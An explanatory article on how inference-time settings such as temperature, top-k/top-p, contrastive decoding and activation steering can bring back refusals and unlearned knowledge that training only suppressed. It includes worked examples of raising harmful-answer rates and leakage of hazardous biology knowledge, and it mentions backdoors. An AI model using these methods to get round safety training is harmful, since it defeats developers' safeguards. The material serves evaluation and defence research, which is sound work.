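# How inference-time settings can bring back behavior that training suppressed in AI models

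## How a model's output is produced and which settings change it

A generative AI model produces text, images or other material using patterns learned from a very large collection of examples. Its output depends partly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and partly on inference-time settings, which somebody chooses each time the model runs ("inference" means running a trained model). These settings change the output without changing the weights. Developers use training to make a model rarely do unwanted things, such as explain how to commit a crime or recite a private document, but changing the settings sometimes makes this behavior frequent again.

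### How a language model picks a word

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of some tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes every result positive and makes them all add up to 1:

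pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a user asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse. The network gives "Sorry" a logit of 4, "Well" a logit of 2 and "Sure" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each by 63 gives "Sorry" a probability of 86.7%, "Well" 11.7% and "Sure" 1.6%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change them, and a gap of 2 always makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

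The model has not yet produced a word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates adjusting the probabilities from making a random draw from the adjusted ones, two operations that most accounts treat as one. He compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. In the example, "Sorry" covers the line from 0 to 0.867, "Well" covers it from there to 0.984, and "Sure" covers the rest. A dart at 0.42 gives "Sorry" and a dart at 0.99 gives "Sure", as about one throw in 63 does. Adjusting the probabilities means resizing the pieces before the throw, or deleting the smallest ones and stretching the rest to fill the line.

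Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. Someone who tested this model only with greedy decoding would see "Sorry" on every run and could easily mistake the 1.6% probability for zero.

After choosing a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the network again, so each new token depends on the prompt and everything generated so far. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes the possible responses as a tree that branches at every step, with each complete response as one path through it. A response sampled in this way is called a rollout. A 500-token rollout takes 500 draws, so unlikely tokens have many chances to appear. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a rollout of that length is almost certain to contain at least one.

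An early token can also change the rest of the response. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained to forget particular facts. When sampling happened to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, the probabilities of the tokens that completed it rose sharply. Refusals are similarly sensitive to early tokens, because safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a response, according to earlier work cited by Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Starting a response with "Sure" may therefore affect much of what follows.

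An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability unless a setting removes it, and a language model can in principle produce any text. This is equally true of a model with random weights, so it is little evidence of what a model has learned. The informative measure is how likely a behavior is compared with its likelihood in a model that never learned it.

### How an image generator works

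Most image generators discussed in this literature are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Developers train a network by adding noise to real pictures and having it predict the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied generator. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, a denoising network uses those numbers at every step, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than working on the about 3.1 million numbers in a 1024 by 1024 color picture (*Steering Away from Memorization*,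 2026). At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and a setting called the guidance scale multiplies it.

### What the different kinds of training do

**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A language model is trained to predict the next token, and the result is called a base model. Aboulalaâ shows that the training penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a text in the training data approaches zero, while nothing directly penalizes probability given to other texts. A base model therefore tends to spread its probability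 widely, including over kinds of text that developers don't want in a product.

**Safety training** starts from such a model and teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward responses that people prefer and penalize those that people reject. A related method, direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback has two terms. One raises the reward, and the other charges the model for moving away from its starting point, at a price β. Aboulalaâ gives the solution:

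new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total. If the base model gives a harmful response 10% of the time, and that response's reward is lower than that of every alternative by five times β, its probability falls to about one in 1,300. A user might never see the response, but its probability stays above zero because the formula only multiplies the old probability by a small positive number. Actual training only approximates this ideal solution, so the formula cannot be used to determine what happened inside any particular model.

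**Unlearning** is training meant to make a language model lose specific knowledge, such as personal data, copyrighted text or information useful for weapons, while keeping its other abilities. Developers typically work with a "forget set" of material to lose and a "retain set" of material to keep. Some methods run ordinary training in reverse on the forget set to make the correct answers less likely. Another method alters the network's internal representations of that material.

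**Concept erasure** has the same purpose for image generators. It aims to stop the model from depicting a specific thing, such as a living artist's style or sexual imagery. One common method retrains the denoising network so that when the prompt contains "Van Gogh", it predicts the noise that the original network would have predicted for "artist". Other methods calculate the change to the weights directly, without further training. Kim and Qi also count as concept erasure techniques that intervene only while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. A person who runs the model on their own machine can leave those techniques out.

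### Four families of settings

Sampling settings adjust the probabilities just before each token is drawn. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it makes them less equal. In the example, raising it from 1 to 2 would increase the probability of "Sure" from 1.6% to 9.0%. Top-p removes the least likely tokens. Users can change either setting by typing a number, as long as the interface has a field for it.

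Contrastive decoding chooses tokens using the difference between two sets of predictions, such as those of one model before and after its safety training. It requires access to the logits or probabilities of the candidate tokens, while an ordinary user sees only finished text. It usually also requires running a second model alongside the first. The technique can weaken or strengthen a model's safety behavior. Howard and colleagues describe a defense, SafeDecoding, that shifts a model's probabilities toward those of a second model with extra safety training.

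Activation steering acts earlier, inside the network. To turn text into logits, the network passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and steering adds a scaled vector to them. This requires access to the model's internals. Interest in the method comes partly from the finding, which Howard and colleagues build on, that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations.

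The guidance scale is a setting in image generators that adjusts the predicted noise at every step. Raising it makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Like temperature, it is a single number that users can change if the software lets them.

| Family | Where it acts | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings (temperature, top-p) | Token probabilities, just before each draw | A parameter field |
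| Contrastive decoding | Logits or probabilities, before each draw | Output probabilities, and usually a second model |
| Activation steering | Activations, between the network's layers | The model's internals |
| Guidance scale | Predicted noise, at each step of making an image | A parameter field |

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Access to a model's settings and internals depends mainly on who runs it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. A person who has a language model's weights and enough hardware can set any temperature, read every logit and change any activation. If the developer has also published an earlier version of the model, the same person can run the two side by side. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open models takes substantial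 computing power and expertise, and they expect misuse of those models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. The best open models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A hosted service keeps the weights on the provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, receive the output, and can change only the settings the provider offers. Providers have been offering fewer of these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned developers in October that requests setting temperature, top-p or top-k (a cutoff similar to top-p) can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models now reject any sampling values other than the defaults. Providers can also monitor use and add filters that block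 some requests and responses. A refusal from a hosted service may therefore come from a filter, which would make it poor evidence about the model itself.

The default temperature varies between services. Aboulalaâ lists a default of 1.0 for the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 0.6 for DeepSeek's web interface. The standard tests of unlearning mostly use greedy decoding instead, which is convenient and gives the same answer every time.

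Results under one setting partly carry over to others, though how robust refusals look depends on whether one counts responses or prompts. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. But when the researchers drew ten responses to each prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that did not refuse.

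When a behavior reappears under a new setting, that does not prove that training had left it in place. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from a news article about buses in Poland, where route 669 replaces route 666. Under greedy decoding, three models that had gone through unlearning answered a question about the new number with irrelevant text. Each produced 669 at least once in 64 sampled responses, but so did the control, a model retrained without the articles in the forget set. With 64 attempts and a question that mentions route 666, a model could easily guess 669 by chance.

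Both results bear on what we can conclude about a model at other settings when it no longer shows a behavior at its default settings.

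## The difference between suppressing a behavior and removing it

When a model stops showing a behavior at its default settings, training may have destroyed whatever produced the behavior, or may only have made it very rare. It is often impossible to tell which from the outputs alone, because a model that never had the behavior doesn't show it either. The definitions below use a model that never had the behavior as the standard of comparison.

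### Suppressed, removed and introduced

Training has **suppressed** a behavior if the behavior is now rare but still more likely, or easier to restore, than in a baseline model that never had it. Training has **removed** the behavior if no tested setting restores it beyond the baseline model's level. A setting has **introduced** the behavior if the setting itself creates it, in which case the same setting produces it about as often in the baseline model. Recovery means making a suppressed behavior frequent again, so producing an introduced behavior does not count as recovery.

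The standard for removal comes from research on deleting training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define successful deletion as producing a model that nobody can distinguish, within a stated tolerance, from one retrained without the data. They argue that many methods labeled "unlearning" do something else, such as lowering the probability of certain answers or teaching the model to refuse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most gradient-based methods on the lowest of three levels, where the model stops producing the material under standard prompts but other prompts or decoding strategies may still bring it out. Reaching the highest level, equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the data, remains an open problem for large models.

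The definition of suppression includes "or easier to restore" because a suppressed answer can be less likely than one the model never learned. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. Some versions were never trained on 48 of those people. Others learned about all of them and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the facts stayed in those layers. The answers of the two kinds of model were almost indistinguishable, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the city from a model's activations, scored 0.81 to 0.91.

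Yet the models that still held the facts gave the correct city far less probability than models that had never learned them. In GPT-2 Small, the smaller model, a typical probability was about 1 in 8,000 for the version that never learned the city and about 1 in 10²⁰ for one of the frozen versions. Part of that drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people whom no version had learned about, but the larger part was specific to the forgotten people. Never having learned somebody's birthplace would not make a model rank the true city below the others. An auditor who looked only for unusually high probabilities would have missed these facts.

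Two models can produce nearly identical outputs and still differ in what they retain from earlier training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English and Korean, then trained it further to copy the outputs of a model trained only on English. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the copy learned Korean much faster. A copy that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The first copy had therefore retained something from its starting weights that did not show in its outputs.

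A claim that a behavior has been removed always rests on a finite set of tests. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), passing a test protocol supports a removal claim only for the paths, conditions and times that the protocol covers. Retraining changes the weights, so it is not an inference-time setting. But if brief retraining restores a behavior unusually fast, the behavior counts as suppressed, even if nobody has yet shown that an inference-time setting can restore it.

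### Why common safety training suppresses

The formula given earlier for reinforcement learning from human feedback comes from maximizing this quantity:

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

The divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of log(new probability / base probability). At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. That requires the following quantity to be the same for every response:

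reward − β × log(new probability / base probability)

Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z, the normalizer, is the sum of base probability × exp(reward / β) over all responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. It covers more than one kind of training. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum without reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to training on checkable results, such as correct answers to math problems, where only the source of the reward differs.

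Suppose the base model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, and that this response's reward divided by β is −4.6 while every other response scores 0. Since exp(−4.6) is about 0.01, the harmful response's share falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001. Dividing by Z, which is about 0.999, barely changes this. In a million such requests, the model would give the harmful response about ten times instead of a thousand.

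No finite penalty reduces the harmful response's probability to zero. As the new probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so below some point, raising the probability slightly improves the total, however bad the response's reward. Repeating the training doesn't bring the probability to zero either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that repeating the training k times, starting each round from the previous result, has the same optimum as dividing β by k. Three rounds would turn −4.6 into −13.8 and leave the harmful response at about 1 in a billion. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this kind of training "support-preserving", meaning that every output that was possible before training stays possible.

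Under other objectives, the optimal model gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. In theory, a hard rule could also produce zeros by multiplying the probability of each forbidden response by zero and rescaling the rest. But a network that ends in a softmax can only approximate a probability of zero.

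Actual training also stops before reaching the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the identity as a result that holds in the limit and is only suggestive of what happens in practice. It also notes that stopping early itself acts as a penalty.

### From a residue to a recovered behavior

The argument that settings can bring back suppressed behavior is that training leaves traces of the behavior in the model, someone can find a direction for those traces, and a setting can push outputs along that direction, so the behavior returns.

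Kaleem's frozen models and the Korean experiment support the step about residue, though only in small models. A residue is not inevitable, since the copy that started from random weights showed almost none. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the base and safety-trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on, so safety training had changed the model's predictions of later tokens much less. They also counted the tokens to which the base model gives more probability than the safety-trained model does, but that count is weaker evidence. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ will have such tokens, and most of the ones they found were punctuation, formatting and common words.

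Finding a direction is easy for someone who has both versions of the model. Rearranging the identity shows that their log-probabilities differ by the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this difference directly, token by token. Without the earlier version, a tester has to find the direction inside the network. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, identified internal features of image classifiers that were specific to the unlearned class, amplified them, and found that most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested had only suppressed the class.

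A linear probe can miss what unlearning leaves behind. In Kaleem's experiments, linear probes performed about as well on models treated with two common unlearning methods as on a model that was never taught the facts. The treated models still relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model, slightly faster with one method and much faster with the other.

Pushing outputs along a known direction is a matter of arithmetic. Reichherzer and colleagues define

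log pₐ = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(tuned)] − constant

An amplification strength α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Positive values go past the base model, exaggerating the reversal of fine-tuning. The log odds between any two tokens change linearly with α. If the formula is applied to whole responses in the earlier example, the probability of the harmful response rises from 1 in 100,000 at α = −1 to 1 in 1,000 at α = 0, about 9% at α = 1 and about 91% at α = 2. Real systems apply the formula one token at a time, so the rate for complete responses may not rise this regularly.

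Contrastive decoding reveals what the two models can do together, but it cannot show that the fine-tuned weights kept the behavior. At α = 0 the output is the base model's, which had the behavior all along, so the behavior would return even if fine-tuning had removed it completely. The behavior may also come back in a different form. Reichherzer and colleagues amplified security failures in code, and for two of their twelve targets on a coding benchmark, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs that ordinary sampling had produced.

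### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

A softmax gives every text some probability, so a critic could object that a small remaining probability of a harmful response does not prove that the behavior was suppressed rather than removed. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of memorized text, compares this to monkeys at typewriters, who would eventually produce a Dickens novel without having memorized it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that a text with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n independent attempts. This chance approaches 1 as n grows whenever p is above zero. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a tester who samples 100,000 responses has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

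The objection is right that the mere possibility of an output proves nothing, but an output that is much likelier than expected can still be evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) holds that a claim of memorization is valid only relative to how predictable the text is in general. Unlike a monkey typing at random, a good language model already favors fluent, grammatical sentences over gibberish. Memorized passages can still be many orders of magnitude likelier than that baseline, far too much for coincidence. In the running example, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be strong evidence if a model that never had the behavior produced it once in 10 million tries, but no evidence if that model produced it equally often.

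In Kaleem's results, the model that once had the behavior showed less of it than the model that never did, until someone intervened. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both models under the same setting and measuring whether the behavior increases more in the one that once had it.

### Four tests of recovery

The most important test is a comparison with a model retrained without the data. This comparison exposed the lucky guesses about the Polish bus route in the experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues. Retraining a frontier model costs too much, so Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the strongest version saved before training on the disputed data, or a smaller retraining study. The comparison is harder for behavior suppressed by safety training, because the base model usually had the behavior too. The closest substitute in that case is a model whose developers filtered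 the relevant material out of its pretraining data.

A second test, which matters most for activation steering, replaces the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length. Adding any large vector to a network's activations disturbs the network, and that disturbance alone might break a refusal. If the random vectors restore the behavior as often as the chosen one, the chosen direction carries no special information.

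The output also has to be coherent, because a model pushed hard enough may emit fragments that happen to contain the right word. Kaleem's main rule accepted an unlearned model only if its perplexity on ordinary sentences, a measure of how badly it predicts them, had risen by no more than 20%. A second run on the larger model allowed 35% for two of the methods. A similar cap suits tests of inference-time settings. Incoherence can also make a behavior look suppressed. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, then tried several ways of stopping this behavior. On the small model Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, cut hint-following from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly,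 so it had mostly stopped answering them.

Finally, the tester must not choose the strength by checking which one gives the right answer. Kaleem's experiment had 12 possible cities, so a blind guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Someone who tried ten strengths, got an independent guess from each and kept the best would find the "forgotten" city 58% of the time. The tester can avoid this by choosing the strength on half of the material and scoring the other half. Reichherzer and colleagues instead choose α by scanning responses that nobody has labeled as failures or successes.

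### Directed and undirected settings

Temperature is an undirected setting. It divides every logit by the same number, so it favors no particular behavior and never changes the ranking of the tokens. Adding noise during image generation is also undirected. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) uses added noise to test whether erasure destroyed a concept or only taught the model to avoid it. The test generates several images and keeps the one closest to the erased concept, so a control would need the same selection.

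Contrastive decoding pushes toward the difference between two models, activation steering toward a chosen vector, and the guidance scale toward a prompt. These directed settings are more powerful than temperature, but the direction itself may supply the behavior that the tester claims to have found. If a behavior reappears when only the temperature is changed, and does so more often than in a control, that is better evidence that it is still in the weights. The test with random directions applies only to directed settings.

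Moving toward the base model brings back behavior that training suppressed, while moving away from it (an α below −1 in the formula above) exaggerates what training added. Bach and colleagues used exaggeration as a defense, lowering the scores of tokens that were more likely under the base model. In their test, an attack that forced the first four tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 47.5% of the time against ordinary decoding and 0.2% of the time against the exaggerated version. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by a point or two. Exaggeration can also make a rare side effect of fine-tuning common enough to notice. Training added that behavior, so it is not a recovered one, and the base model is the natural control.

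### Hard cases

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. On other prompts, the model may behave like one that never had the backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger could wrongly report that it was removed. The definitions therefore have to cover both a behavior and the prompts that set it off. An untreated backdoor is still present when the prompt contains its trigger, so it is neither suppressed nor removed. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove a backdoor, even though removing the influence of the data that planted it should remove the backdoor too.

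The hint-following models of He and colleagues behave much like this, and the baseline matters when interpreting their results. In the original GPT-OSS-20B, the larger model, planted hints flipped 26.1% of otherwise correct answers. Training it to follow hints raised the rate to 70.3%. Fine-tuning on correct answers then reduced it to 5.9%, and further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%. The suppression had weakened, but there was no hint-following above the original level to explain.

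Training the treated model on 2,000 new examples of hint-following brought the rate back only to 35.5%, whereas training the original model on 2,000 examples had raised it to 70.3%. If the two runs were of similar length, the behavior was harder to train into the treated model than into one that had never had it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if some of the behavior had remained after treatment.

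Knowledge that a model can work out again also poses a difficulty. If the same fact appears elsewhere in the remaining data, or follows from it, a properly retrained model will still know it, and Yoon and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should too. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used indirect questions to reach forgotten facts, such as asking for the continent of a person's country instead of the country. In one 8-billion-parameter model, one unlearning method cut accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chained two facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backward from a false consequence. Direct questions can therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten. But the scores compare the unlearned model with the original, not with a retrained one, so they cannot separate retained knowledge from inference or good guessing.

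The last case is a behavior that appears only when α is very large. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to compare secret codes in a way that does not leak information through timing. A sample of 2,000 ordinary responses from either the base model or the fine-tuned one typically contained no failures. At α = 4.5, far past the base model, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. That result alone does not show suppression, because at a large enough α the model always picks the token whose probability fine-tuning cut by the largest factor, however rare it was in both models and whether it is a comma or part of a security flaw. The same α also shifts the outputs of different fine-tunes by different amounts, so Reichherzer and colleagues compare shifts by how far the outputs diverge from the base model's. To confirm that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer, they needed a few hundred thousand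 ordinary responses from the two models.

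## Temperature, top-p and repeated sampling

Sampling settings don't target any particular behavior, so whether they bring back a suppressed one depends on how much training lowered its probability and on how likely the alternative outputs are.

### The formulas

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax step:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A higher temperature narrows the gaps. A token whose logit is d below another's is exp(−d / T) times as likely.

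Top-k and top-p shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p starts from the most probable token and keeps adding the next one until their probabilities total at least p. Either way, the tokens outside the kept group S get a probability of zero, and the program rescales the rest:

qᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ, with the sum running over the tokens j in S

Top-k sampling always draws from the same number of tokens, while top-p sampling draws from more tokens when the model spreads its probability over many of them. A top-p of 1 keeps the whole vocabulary.

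### Why a high temperature mostly produces noise

Suppose that after safety training, the logit for "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer, is 8 lower than the logit for "Sorry". The odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are about 1 to 3,000 at a temperature of 1 and 1 to 55 at a temperature of 2. If the vocabulary held only these two tokens, this doubling of the temperature would make "Sure" more than 50 times as likely.

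A real vocabulary also holds tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point. If we add 50,000 of them to the example, each 15 logits below "Sorry", they share 1.5% of the probability at T = 1. Raising T to 2 multiplies a token's odds relative to "Sorry" by exp(d / 2), which is 55 for "Sure" but about 1,800 for each nonsense token. The nonsense tokens then take 96.4% of the probability, so gibberish mostly replaces the refusal, while "Sure" rises only from 0.033% to 0.064%.

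Truncation changes this result. The table assumes that the program applies temperature first and truncation second, as common software does.

| Setting | "Sorry" | "Sure" | All nonsense tokens | "Sure" at least once in 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 98.5% | 0.033% | 1.5% | 4% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 2, no truncation | 3.5% | 0.064% | 96.4% | 8% |
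| T = 2, top-p 0.95 | 3.7% | 0.067% | 96.3% | 8% |
| T = 2, top-k 20 | 97.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 90% |

With top-k at 20, only 18 nonsense tokens survive, and "Sure" gets nearly all the benefit of the higher temperature. Top-p does not help in this way here. At T = 1, "Sorry" alone exceeds 95%, so top-p removes "Sure" and repeated sampling cannot produce it at that step. At T = 2, top-p must keep about 47,000 nonsense tokens to reach 95%.

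Howard and colleagues had this problem with Llama-3.1-8B, which defaults to a top-p of 0.9 and no top-k. Their detector marked 70.5% of its responses as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0. When they switched the model to p-less sampling, which adapts the cutoff to how spread out the probabilities are, its text stayed coherent. Better truncation makes high temperatures useful for creative writing, but it also means the model can give a readable answer when a refusal fails at a high temperature.

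### Why repetition helps, and how much

The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for k independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where each try is a single draw of the first token.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average rate in it overstates the effect of repetition when rates differ between prompts. If ten prompts each produce the behavior 10% of the time, ten tries per prompt will bring it out on about 65% of them. If one prompt always produces the behavior and the other nine never do, the average rate is still 10%, but ten tries bring it out on only 10% of the prompts. Measurements of repeated sampling therefore have to count successes separately for each prompt.

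### Measuring leaks after unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues built such a measure, called leak@k, for models that have gone through unlearning. Each response gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing response out of k:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

The simplest way to estimate it is to draw k responses and take the highest score, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number of responses, n, and average over every possible group of k. When the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and c of the n responses leak, the estimate is

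1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. For graded scores, they repeat the calculation at every threshold between 0 and 1 and integrate the results.

They used n = 200 and values of k up to 128. At k = 128, the measure is very sensitive to rare events. If only one of the 200 responses to a question contains the answer, a random group of 128 includes it 64% of the time, so the question scores 0.64. The average over a whole benchmark is much steadier. When they repeated the evaluation of one model 25 times, the standard deviation of that average at k = 128 was 0.0066.

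They applied the measure to three benchmarks:

- TOFU contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget 20 of them, or 400 questions. A classifier checks whether a response implies the correct answer. The model was the small Llama-3.2-1B.
- MUSE-News asks 100 questions about BBC news articles. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, and the model was Llama 2 7B.
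- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. Zephyr-7B answered multiple-choice questions and also wrote free-form answers, which a second language model graded.

On TOFU and MUSE-News, leakage rose with the number of responses for nearly every unlearning method and setting. The models' scores on questions whose answers they were supposed to remember barely changed between settings, so the randomness had not simply broken them. The test is also quick, as generating 200 responses to each of the 400 TOFU questions took about ten minutes on Nvidia A40 chips.

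On WMDP, models unlearned with RMU leaked more of the targeted knowledge as sampling became more random. With NPO, accuracy stayed at 26% under every setting, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But when the NPO model was given a fifth option of not knowing the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish, so it had not cleanly forgotten the material.

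A simple average can miss these changes. On TOFU, the model treated with NPO leaked in 19.0% of responses under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling at a temperature of 1. The average barely moved because two opposite shifts almost canceled out. Many questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding no longer were, and responses to the previously safe questions now leaked 10.7% of the time. Responses to questions that had always leaked under greedy decoding now did so only 62.4% of the time.

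### Top-p against temperature

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the number of samples, k, grew, even at temperature 1.0. With top-p at 1.0, the models leaked even at temperature 0.2.

The formulas explain much of this. At a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token is the only one kept whenever its probability is at least 20%. The model therefore almost always picks that token, and temperature has little effect. Leaks at a temperature of 0.2 also indicate that some forgotten answers had logits close to those of the answers that replaced them, because that temperature multiplies every gap between logits by five. A token 8 logits behind its rival would have almost no chance of being picked, but a token 1 logit behind would still have a probability of about 0.7%, and a 58% chance of appearing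 at least once in 128 tries.

The result therefore partly reflects how low top-p was set. In the studies of refusals described below, the models' default top-p values are between 0.8 and 0.95. Changing top-p within that range removes or restores only the less likely tokens, and temperature can have a larger effect than at lower top-p values.

### What a model that never saw the data can guess

The TOFU scores at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 no longer look alarming when compared with those of a model retrained without the data on the 20 authors.

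| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had nothing to leak, yet its score rose from 0.169 to 0.622. Most of NPO's 0.745 could therefore be lucky guessing, and only the excess of 0.123 over the retrained model is evidence that something remained. That excess is substantial, at almost half of the gap between the retrained model and the original. For GradDiff, which runs training in reverse on the material to forget while training normally on the rest, the excess was about 80% of the gap. BLUR-NPO and LoUK both finished below the retrained model, so their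 rising scores are not evidence of recovery, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count them among the methods that leak.

Some TOFU questions have answers that are easy to guess. One asks how an author describes their gender identity, and the correct answer is that the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. A model with no information about the author could infer this from the question. The classifier also accepts any answer that implies the correct one, so a model that makes many varied guesses is more likely to have one accepted.

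Other questions are much harder to answer correctly by luck, such as one about the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on May 25, 1930. With top-p at 1.0, the model treated with NPO gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, at least once in 128 responses. The retrained model's most revealing response gave a different name, Amos Golan. This single example doesn't establish a rate, but this kind of difference distinguishes suppressed knowledge from chance.

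Comparing the growth of the scores helps too. If every question had the retrained model's average chance of 16.9%, 128 tries would answer practically all of them. The actual score of 0.622 implies that the model guesses some answers often and others almost never. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize the growth as

1 − leak@k = (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

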